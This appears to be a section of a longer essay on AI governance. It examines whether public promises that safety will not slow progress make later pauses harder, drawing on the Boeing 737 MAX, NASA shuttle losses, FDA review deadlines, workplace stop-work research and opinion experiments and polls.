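In 2011, Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient aircraft, and Boeing responded by putting larger engines on its existing 737. It told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to the new version, the 737 MAX, after a computer course, without simulator training. In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

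The new engines sat further forward and higher, and in some manoeuvres they could tip the nose up too far. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. Boeing recognised early on that the software might lead to simulator training. At the June 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

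The training goal affected other decisions too. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training. In July 2014, Boeing announced that pilots would not need simulator training, although the FAA was still questioning this and did not decide for another two years. The FAA then provisionally approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote about simulator training: "Boeing will not allow that to happen". Later that year, he persuaded an airline not to give its pilots simulator training.

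In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to react when the MCAS software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a pilot will react within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or the airlines, and it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made the software push down the noses of two new aircraft, and the crashes killed 346 people.

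The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. But the internal documents are good evidence regardless of who collected them, because employees wrote them years before the crashes. They show that the training goal influenced how Boeing described the software and which safety features it added, but not that the goal alone caused the crashes. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a serious design fault however much training pilots had. Even without the contract, Boeing had reasons to avoid simulator training, since airlines dislike paying for it and could buy from Airbus. The contract meant that Boeing would also owe money if the training was required.

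This is one of the few cases with a written record of the reversal cost, the price of going back on an earlier statement. The earlier formula for deciding whether to pause shows how much it should have mattered. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion in direct costs from the crashes and the grounding that followed. If it had foreseen a loss of that size, a $391 million payment to Southwest would have raised the reduction in risk needed to justify simulator training by about two percentage points ($391 million divided by $20 billion). That is a small increase, and counting the victims' loss would make it smaller. But the committee describes nothing as deliberate as this calculation. Employees made a series of smaller choices about wording, manuals and features, and each time the training requirement probably seemed a more immediate concern than the risk of a crash.

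Like Boeing, an AI company has a close rival, and its staff see test results that outsiders do not and help decide whether a new ability is different enough to need stricter treatment. An employee deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold faces much the same temptation as the employees who discussed MCAS. But Boeing made a specific promise about one safety measure to a named buyer, and would owe that buyer money if it broke the promise. No AI company is known to owe a customer money if a safety test takes too long. A chief executive's general remark that safety need not slow innovation should therefore have a weaker effect than Boeing's promise.

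### NASA and the nineteenth of February

Boeing's rivalry with Airbus makes it hard to tell how much the promise mattered. NASA had no competitor about to launch a space shuttle, so its experience helps separate the effect of a promise from the effect of competition.

In 2001, the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. The key date in its new plan was 19 February 2004, when a shuttle would launch Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. NASA risked losing support for expanding the station if it missed this date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the date affected shuttle managers, who had to deliver the station's parts.

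The board thought the date had been realistic when NASA chose it, and managers assumed they could get more time if they needed it. But by late summer 2002, delays had used up most of the slack, and meeting the date would take 10 launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. At monthly briefings for NASA's administrator, typically more than half the slides dealt with how many days of margin remained. Managers arranged holiday work and a third shift, and dropped or postponed some tests. In December, they estimated Node 2 would probably launch one to two months late, but kept the official target.

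The board connected this date to a safety decision about foam. On 7 October 2002, a piece of insulation about a foot long broke off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and damaged one of the boosters. NASA had treated every earlier loss it had noticed from that part of the tank as a formal anomaly, which meant someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next flight. This time, managers only asked for a study, due after the next launch, and then let the deadline slip until after the following launch, which was Columbia's. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

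The board found only that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the October foam. Senior managers denied undue pressure. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager reported no schedule pressure while the workers, "to a person", reported a lot. The board believed the workers. They were speaking after the accident, when people naturally look for causes, but the December charts, which predate the accident, support their account.

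Yet NASA sometimes stopped flights despite the promised date. In the summer of 2002, technicians found cracks in the fuel lines of one shuttle, and NASA grounded the whole fleet although the schedule was already tight. This was a sacrifice judgement in Woods's sense, because NASA gave up time before it was certain of the danger. But it kept flying after the foam loss in October, when the promised date was still the same.

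One difference is that the cracks were a surprise, whereas shuttles had been losing foam since 1981 and it had never destroyed one. Another is that the grounding had used up the remaining margin, so a second stop would have disrupted the schedule more. NASA also had to bring a crew back from the station before their stay exceeded a 180-day limit. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that a promised date does most harm when the hazard is familiar.

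NASA had made its promise to the people who controlled its funding, so the closest equivalent is an AI company that has told investors when to expect its next model. The resemblance is loose, because NASA had promised a date and never said that safety would take no time. NASA also had to fly station missions in a fixed order, so one late launch delayed all the later ones, whereas an AI company that holds back one model can often keep selling another.

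### Vaughan's explanation of Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who testified to the Columbia board, had spent years studying the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger. It broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed in the cold. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. Many people concluded that NASA had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to its schedule.

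In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan rejected this account. She found that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not thought they were taking an unusual risk. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the seals, though the design did not allow for any erosion. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the seal still had enough margin, and approved the next flight. They came to expect damage that would once have alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The managers were also capable of delay, and had postponed the same launch several times in the preceding week.

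If Vaughan is right, few leaders know that a pause would be safer but reject it because they can't bear to break a promise. They don't weigh the promise against the danger, since they don't think there is much danger. This is a serious objection to theories based on reversal costs, especially to the idea that leaders would stop if they were freed from their promises.

But a promise about speed could still do harm earlier, by changing what people regard as normal. Richard Feynman, the physicist who served on the Challenger commission, thought that engineers often could not meet strict safety criteria in time to keep to a launch schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes him as writing that in such cases, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered". Vaughan also saw pressure to produce as part of the culture in which engineers made their judgements.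 On this view, the schedule had helped to loosen the safety standard over several years, and so did not override it on the night before the launch.

The Columbia board applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to the shuttle's foam loss. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but over 113 missions managers came to see the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. Most of this change happened long before anyone set the 19 February 2004 deadline, so the deadline can explain at most the last part of it.

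Vaughan's theory is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Engineers who repeatedly accept a fault may be lowering their standards, or they may be correctly learning that it is harmless, and a series of successful flights is consistent with both. An AI company faces the same uncertainty if it releases a model after an inconclusive test, sees no disaster, and then gets an inconclusive result for its next model. It has learned something from the first release, but less than it may think, especially if the newer model is more capable. Companies can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would count as a warning, as safety frameworks are supposed to do. NASA had written such a rule for foam, but the rule did not help once managers stopped applying it.

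### Deadlines for reviewing drugs

Research on drug approval can include every drug, even those that caused no trouble, whereas accident investigators start with a disaster and trace its causes.

In 1992, Congress passed a law under which drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, it promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

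This bargain is one of the best real examples supporting the argument for promising speed. It gave companies faster decisions and the public more people checking drugs. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics said it made the FDA too dependent on the industry's money, but for years nobody had effectively studied how the deadlines affected safety.

In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn gathered the approval times of all new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that after the deadlines began, approvals bunched just before them. They then checked whether the drugs in those bunches had more problems later, such as safety withdrawals or new label warnings.

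The study reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. When it came out, Carpenter said these drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market over safety concerns, and two to seven times as likely to get new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind (quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety*, 2008). The team later corrected its data, so these multiples should not be treated as final. The FDA disputed the finding from the start, as Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports, and FDA economists challenged the analysis in the same medical journal. Because withdrawals are rare, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the estimate substantially.

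In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues returned to the question in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees and suggested that deadlines might cut short discussion late in a review. The second study makes the original finding more credible, but it is not independent confirmation because Carpenter led both.

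An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would bunch near the deadline and have more problems later even if reviewers didn't hurry. Drugs approved soon after a missed deadline are a fairer comparison because they should be at least as difficult. If they turn out safer than drugs approved just before the deadline, difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

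A deadline can do some harm and still be worth having. In 2005, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law and its successor had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn was about 56,000 years. Slow reviews harm people with deadly diseases, and delaying AI could harm people in the same way by holding up some of its possible benefits, such as new medicines. But a bad drug harms the people who take it and the FDA can withdraw it, whereas the worst AI accidents might harm everyone and be impossible to reverse.

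Carpenter and his co-authors wanted to keep the extra reviewers and rely less on deadlines. Psychiatric Times quotes their view that this would be just as efficient without the added risk. This would be the best outcome if Congress could achieve it, but drug companies agreed to pay the fees partly because they expected quicker decisions. Advocates of AI testing would face the same difficulty if they dropped their assurances about speed.

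The FDA is a regulator, so its experience is better evidence about government reviews of AI than about decisions inside a company. The 30-day limit in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is a similar promise, though that scheme is voluntary. A company's safety team is in a comparable position when it has to finish testing by a launch date. Its position may be worse if it can only advise on the launch, because it can't block the release when it still has doubts. An FDA reviewer with doubts can meet the deadline by refusing approval, since the deadline is only for a decision.

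Carpenter's method would also work on AI. If companies recorded when they planned to release each model, when testing finished and what problems users found later, researchers could see whether approvals bunched just before launch dates and whether those models had more problems after release. With so few frontier models, it would take years to get a reliable answer.

### Why workers with the right to stop carry on

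Many industrial companies tell every worker to stop a job that looks unsafe, a policy known as stop-work authority. Formally, this gives workers much more authority than AI companies give their staff. Workers often do not use it, and training courses tend to be based on the assumption that they lack the courage.

*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping work depends on procedures, relations with other people and technical features of the job, as well as on individual willingness. Rules can help, because a worker who sees someone breaking one has a reason to step in that doesn't depend on personal judgement. A clear threshold in a safety framework could give an engineer the same support.

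Under this kind of policy, workers have to deliver the safety that the company has promised. The schedule usually stays the same when a job is stopped, so the person who stopped it may have to explain the lost time to a supervisor or waiting colleagues. A no-slowdown promise from the company's leaders could make this worse, since it implies that a well-run safety process would not have lost any time. Weber and colleagues did not study such promises, so this is an inference from their result.

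The psychologist Dov Zohar spent decades studying how workers learn their employer's real priorities. Almost every company says that safety comes first, so workers learn little from hearing it. In Zohar's view, they learn from what happens when safety and production conflict, such as whether a supervisor who is behind schedule still insists on a slow but safe procedure. He called the impression that workers come to share a safety climate.

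If Zohar is right, a chief executive's promise may matter less to staff than one visible decision. Anthropic's employees could see that the company would give up features when it moved product engineers to security work in April 2026. OpenAI reportedly planned a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and its employees could draw the opposite conclusion from that. A promise that safety and speed never conflict gives supervisors no guidance on what to do when they do, so staff will watch the first few cases closely.

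Safety climate predicts accidents, though not very strongly. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only about −0.14 for an individual worker's own impression of the climate. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in accidents associated with safety climate, which is about 15% for groups and 2% for individuals.

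The direction of cause is also uncertain. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. People who have seen a colleague get hurt reasonably conclude that their employer does not put safety first. Better evidence comes from a 2002 intervention study by Zohar, who gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety. Their managers used the same information to show that safety mattered. Minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. This suggests that changing what supervisors do can change what workers do, at least for routine hazards in a factory.

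Halting an AI training run is harder to justify to colleagues than stopping a factory machine, even in a company with a good safety climate. A factory worker can often see the danger and is protecting people nearby, while an AI engineer may have only an ambiguous graph as evidence, and the people at risk are mostly elsewhere.

### A cord that workers do pull

The best-known exception is at Toyota. An assembly-line worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the two can fix it before the car reaches the end of that part of the line, the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops until they have dealt with the problem. Workers pull the cord routinely, and their supervisors expect them to.

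Toyota has also always cared about speed and cost. Its managers believe that catching a fault early is cheaper than repairing finished cars, so they could sincerely say that quality does not slow production in the long run. Politicians make the same kind of general promise about AI safety, yet Toyota's has not kept workers from stopping the line. This may be because managers expect short stops and count them as part of making cars efficiently, so pulling the cord does not contradict the promise.

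The design of the cord also keeps the burden of each stop small. A pull initially brings help, and the worker does not have to prove anything beforehand or decide alone when to restart. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts has some of the same features. A company could use many small stops and still be unprepared for a long one, because a six-month pause would need a different decision by different people.

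Toyota's history shows this limit. Assembly workers could pull a cord to stop the line for a badly fitted part, but they could not use it to slow the company's expansion. In 2010, after Toyota had recalled millions of cars, its president, Akio Toyoda, told Congress that the company had grown too quickly and that its priorities of safety first, then quality, then volume had become confused.

Stopping may be common outside Toyota as well. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that workers often decided to stop, but mainly to work out how to do the job and seldom to prevent an accident. Procedures rarely led anyone to stop, because they rarely changed the conditions of the work. This is in some tension with Weber and colleagues' finding that rules help, though both could be right if rules seldom prompt people to stop but give them an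 argument for doing so.

If people stop work mostly to figure out how to proceed, companies that count only dramatic refusals will underestimate how often work stops. The same could be true of AI companies. A researcher who restarts a small experiment because the results look odd has stopped for a safety-related reason, even if no one calls it a pause.

### Disasters get investigated and delays do not

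After the Columbia accident, investigators spent months reading NASA's emails and interviewing its staff. Nobody appointed a board to study the grounding of the shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002, which may have saved seven lives. If managers had postponed Columbia's launch to fix the foam, the delay would have looked like another missed deadline, and no one would have known what it prevented.

This makes it easy to blame promises for too much. Suppose nine in ten large engineering programmes have a promised completion date. Even if such dates had no effect on safety, nine in ten disasters would occur in programmes that had one. Investigators would find countdown clocks and worried emails in nearly all of those programmes, but they would also find them in successful programmes if they looked. Boeing had a countdown clock for the 737 MAX in a conference room, and many companies whose products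 have never hurt anyone probably have one too.

The cases of harm still show how a promise can work. The Boeing minutes show employees choosing a description of their software to avoid extra certification and training. Successful projects don't weaken that evidence, and the same thing could happen elsewhere, including at an AI company. But the minutes can't show how often it happens. Comparisons within a single organisation, such as the small one between NASA's responses to the cracks and the foam, are somewhat better evidence of frequency. Carpenter's research is better still, because it includes all the drugs that the FDA approved without later trouble.

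Benefits are even harder to see. If a promise about speed wins money for inspectors, and one of them gets a faulty part replaced, nothing noticeable happens. The 1992 drug law is unusual because researchers could estimate the effects of both the promise and the haste. Nobody can yet do this for AI, because companies have published their delays only when they chose to, and no disaster has been large enough to force them to release records of the rest.

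## Experiments and surveys on admitting the cost of safety

Experimenters can tell similar groups of people different things and compare their answers, without waiting for a disaster or relying on what companies choose to publish. No published experiment appears to have done this with a promise that AI safety won't slow progress. But several teams have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where a measure that costs voters almost nothing competes with a more effective one that costs them money.

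### An easy measure and a painful one

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether an easy climate measure makes people less willing to accept a hard one. The hard measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The easy one was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. Electricity companies would sign customers up for renewable energy by default but let them opt out.

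In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Some could choose only between the tax and nothing, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

The researchers repeated the comparison in several forms. In later versions, some people decided on the nudge before they heard about the tax.

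| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or offered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat, mild description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, painful description of the tax | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Painful description, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Order of the decisions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
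| Final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support fell every time, though chance could explain any one of the three smallest drops. A nudge about retirement savings left support for the carbon tax unchanged at 44%, so the drops were not simply due to reluctance to choose two policies. The result is more relevant to governments because more than half of the alumni had held jobs that influenced public policy.

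The researchers attribute the result to false hope. People rated the nudge as about as effective as the tax, or more so, although the tax would cut emissions far more. They may have overrated the nudge because they wanted to avoid the painful option. In the final experiment, some people read how little the nudge would achieve before they decided. Of these people, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who saw the nudge first without this information. Support for the nudge was similar in the two groups, at 79% and 82% respectively.

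In AI policy, a law that makes companies publish their safety frameworks resembles the nudge, and a long delay resembles the tax. If the result carries over, advocates who say openly that such a law will not make AI safe by itself would lose little support for it and would leave people more willing to accept a delay.

However, the same experiments suggest that support falls when people are told a hard measure will hurt, which is a different admission from saying that an easy one is not enough. When the tax was the only option, the painful description, which said it would substantially raise the price of transport, heating and electricity, cut support from 72% to 46%. This 26-point drop is larger than any the nudge caused, and it is the best experimental evidence here in favor of people who would rather not mention the downsides of safety.

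These figures give a rough sense of scale for the earlier example, in which a promise tripled the detection of hazards but made companies less willing to stop. The nudge's largest effect, a drop from 45% to 26%, is a proportional cut of about 42%. If a promise had the same proportional effect on the share of detections that lead to a pause, that share would fall from 90% to about 52%. With detection at 60%, companies would then pause for about 31% of hazards, compared with 18% without the promise. If the promise raised detection only from 20% to 30%, they would pause for about 16%, slightly less than without it. An executive's willingness to stop may respond quite differently from a voter's support for a tax. But if the effect is about this size, whether the promise helps or harms depends heavily on how much extra testing it brings about.

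A carbon tax affects every household, whereas a delay to a training run mostly affects a few companies and their investors. Also, no one in these experiments was told that climate policy would be painless. Participants inferred from the existence of an easier option that they could avoid the tax, and an explicit assurance might have a stronger effect.

### People who think they have done enough

A long list of completed safety tests might also weaken support for delay by making people feel that the problem is already under control. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan encouraged households to save electricity. Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there on whether the government should raise taxes on carbon emissions. Half first ticked off the energy-saving actions they already took, and they were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax than the other half, according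 to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017).

Werfel then gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against the tax the most. A checklist containing one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that people need to feel they have made real progress before their support drops. But in another test, which complicates this explanation, people who only ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax. The effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good caused the drop in support, but got no clear answer.

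In a New Zealand study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, researchers gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that this lowered their support for climate policy in farming but was less likely to affect their support for protecting wildlife. As with the retirement nudge, support fell mainly for policies on the same problem.

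Other experiments found little harm or even a benefit. *Moderating spillover*, published in 2021, concluded that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only if, among other conditions, the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and not on industry. Most people would expect AI companies to bear the cost of a delay, so the public may be less prone to this effect than Werfel's respondents were. The companies' own staff are more exposed to it because they did the safety work and would also bear the delay.

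Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) told some Americans about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. People who learned about it were significantly more likely to support a carbon tax, even though it could seem like an ideal excuse to avoid one. Perhaps learning that scientists were considering something so drastic made the problem seem more serious. Similarly, somebody who thinks of a chatbot as a homework aid could become more worried about AI on learning that the company tests whether it can help make biological weapons. Testing could then increase support for a pause even before it found anything.

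These results are too mixed to show that small steps generally crowd out large ones. Crowding out seems more likely when the small step looks like a solution and the large one would be painful for the respondent. A no-slowdown promise encourages people to see the small step as a solution, because it implies that good safety policy already deals with the danger.

### Presenting safety as good for innovation

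Politicians often go beyond saying that safety requires little sacrifice, and present it as a way to speed up adoption or win the AI race. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested a similar strategy for climate policy. They divided 1,664 Americans between two experiments and randomly gave them different reasons to cut emissions. Some read the usual argument, that cutting emissions reduces the risks of climate change. Others read about economic benefits, stronger communities or, in one experiment only, better health.

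The reasons made no significant difference to support for climate policy or to people's willingness to act themselves. They did not win over climate sceptics either, although an earlier study had suggested they might. Bernauer and McGrath think people had already heard so many arguments about climate change that one more short text could not sway them. They advised policymakers to keep talking mainly about climate risk, partly because new arguments would draw attention away from it.

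This weakens the case for a no-slowdown promise, which assumes the assurance wins support that safety advocates could not get otherwise. If "safety is good for growth" persuades no more people than "safety prevents disasters", advocates gain nothing by switching to the growth argument. But Bernauer and McGrath changed only the benefits people read about, not the policy's cost. When Hagmann and his colleagues changed the cost, support fell sharply. People may care much more about what a policy will cost them than about why a politician favours it.

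Opinions about AI were probably less settled in 2023 than opinions about climate change were in 2016, so a new argument about AI might have changed more minds. That difference had presumably shrunk by late 2026, after a summer of accidents and months of public debate about the pace of AI development.

### Breaking a public promise

Suppose the promise succeeds, but a test then reveals a danger and the person who made the promise calls a pause. Experiments on audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for going back on their word, offer some evidence of how severely people would punish that person.

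Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country's invasion of another. Approval was 16 points lower if the president threatened force and then did nothing than if the president stayed out from the start. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

An AI executive who promises not to slow down and then pauses has promised not to act and then acted. In *Backing Out or Backing In* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both this kind of reversal and its opposite, promising to act and then not acting. They recruited 2,226 people online and randomly varied what a president said, what the president then did and, after a reversal, whether the president cited new information.

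| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval when the president cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Comparing presidents who took the same action helps to separate anger about the broken promise or threat from anger about the action itself. The penalty was 22 points for backing out of a threat and 12 points for sending troops after promising to stay out. New information reduced the second penalty to two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and turned the penalty for backing out of a threat into a reward.

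Inconsistency may not explain all of the 12-point penalty. The president who sent troops as promised had first warned the attacker, and some people may have approved of trying that before fighting. Levy and colleagues also suggest that people may have heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now". Many listeners could hear a general assurance about AI the same way, and would then see a later pause as a response to changed circumstances.

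The penalty may also be smaller than it first appeared. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. People again punished a president who backed out of a threat, but a president who broke a promise to stay out got as much support as one who had been consistent. Across the two experiments, the estimated loss of approval from this kind of reversal ranges from zero to 12 points, and new evidence of danger could remove most of it. This is consistent with Sam Altman facing no obvious penalty when he turned from promoting speed to calling for pacing.

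For AI, the new information may be less persuasive than it was in the experiment. Levy and colleagues told people that the president had new intelligence and that military experts agreed with the change, and in a follow-up, either one reduced the penalty on its own. An AI company may have only an ambiguous test result that outside experts dispute, and it may be unable to publish the details without helping criminals. A statement from an independent evaluator should then help the executive more than the company's own word. Embedded evaluators could therefore make an honest pause easier to defend, as well as catch companies that cheat.

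If people punish a broken threat more than a broken promise of restraint, a company should lose more by ignoring its pledge to stop than by pausing after it promised speed. A clear if-then commitment could therefore more than cancel the effect of a no-slowdown promise. There is some reason for doubt, because Anthropic's business did not seem to suffer when it dropped its main pledge to stop. But Anthropic changed the rule before breaking it and gave reasons, so it was more like a president who cites new information for backing down after making a threat than one who simply does nothing.

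People in these experiments judged an imaginary president minutes after reading about the decision, and the president had made only one statement, whereas investors and customers follow a company for years and may have money at stake. Their reaction also depends on whether they already wanted a pause. Research on historical crises found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Similarly, an investor who wants caution will probably forgive an executive who breaks a promise about speed.

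### Experiments on AI policy

The closest experiment on AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

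People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States. People in China also favoured safety, but the difference there could have been due to chance. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, favoured safety more strongly.

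When people had to choose, most chose safety, which counts against the view that the public will accept AI safety only if it comes with a promise of innovation. But the gap was modest, and people rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint when they rated them separately. The proposals were about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not the training of frontier models. None claimed to deliver safety and innovation together, and a proposal that did might have been more popular than those offering only one.

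People with high incomes, university education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. The executives, officials and investors who would decide on a pause mostly belong to this group. A promise not to slow progress could therefore help win over the people who write the rules, even if voters don't need it.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also asked Americans about AI regulation, describing it in several ways. A majority preferred binding oversight to the alternatives under every description, and 86% supported a guaranteed off switch. The consistent majority suggests that advocates have some freedom to be candid. Wording may still affect support, which could fall from 75% to 60%, for example, and remain a majority. An off switch also requires no sacrifice until someone uses it, and people may disagree much more about when to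 do so.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need two stages, because the promise is supposed to help at first and do harm later. In the first stage, everyone would read about the same law requiring safety tests for frontier models. Chance would decide what else they heard:

- One group hears an official promise that the law will not slow AI development.
- Another hears the official admit that it may sometimes delay a model by several months.
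- A third hears nothing about speed.
- The last group hears the promise together with a condition, that work will stop if a test finds a serious danger.

Everyone would then say whether they support the law. A week or two later, they would learn that a test has found a worrying ability in a new model, and that the official wants a three-month delay. They would say whether they support the delay and what they think of the official.

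Researchers would have to ask everyone the second question, including people who opposed the law. If they asked only supporters, the groups would no longer be comparable, because the promise might win over people who care mainly about speed, and those people would be more likely to oppose a delay whatever they had heard.

If about half of people support the delay, the experiment would need roughly 1,570 people in each of its four groups, or nearly 6,300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The researchers should also vary how alarming the test result is, because the difficulty of reversing an earlier position should matter most when the evidence is only moderately worrying. Detecting a five-point difference in the promise's effect between weak and strong evidence would take about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect.

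Even a very good survey experiment would mainly measure what audiences think. To learn how leaders behave, researchers could ask experienced managers to run competing simulated AI companies. Some managers would publicly promise speed, some would inherit a predecessor's promise, and some would make none. All would lose part of a real cash bonus for each week of delay, and much more if they released a dangerous model. This would add the competition and personal responsibility that a survey about an imaginary official leaves out. If the promise changed decisions only when rivals were far behind, for instance, it would matter less in the real industry, where rivals are usually close.

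### Polls that mention slower progress

Opinion polls can show whether the public wants a promise that AI safety will not slow progress, though they can't isolate the effect of making one. In a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

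Gallup (2026) surveyed 3,152 adults with the same partner the following June, but that study's main findings concern how people learn to use AI and what training they want. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February poll of 1,741 registered voters, is a closer match to the 2025 question. Most respondents supported rules that favour safety and data security even if those rules slow development. Most also chose regulation when the question mentioned the possible loss of America's lead, the risk that opponents of a slowdown talk about most.

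Other polls ask about speed without mentioning a cost:

| Poll | What it asked | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules or develop AI as fast as possible | Slower development, or fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Change Research, February 2026 | Support for safety rules | Slower development, or a lost lead over China | Most chose rules |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | None | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
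| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | How fast AI is developing | None | 71% too fast |

The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which found that another 16% were not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the YouGov result.

Gallup mentioned a cost in its question and still got a larger majority than Pew and YouGov, which mentioned none. But Gallup asked about rules, while Pew and YouGov asked about pace, so the difference doesn't show that mentioning a cost makes safety more popular. Gallup also reminded people that going faster could mean fewer safety rules, so it mentioned a cost on both sides.

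There is also a simpler reason why the prospect of slower development put so few people off. People who already think AI is advancing too quickly will not see a slowdown as a drawback, and may see it as a second benefit. Most of the American public holds this view, so promising them that safety will not slow AI rules out something they may welcome. The promise makes more sense when officials and companies address it to investors, to each other, or to people who fear losing to China.

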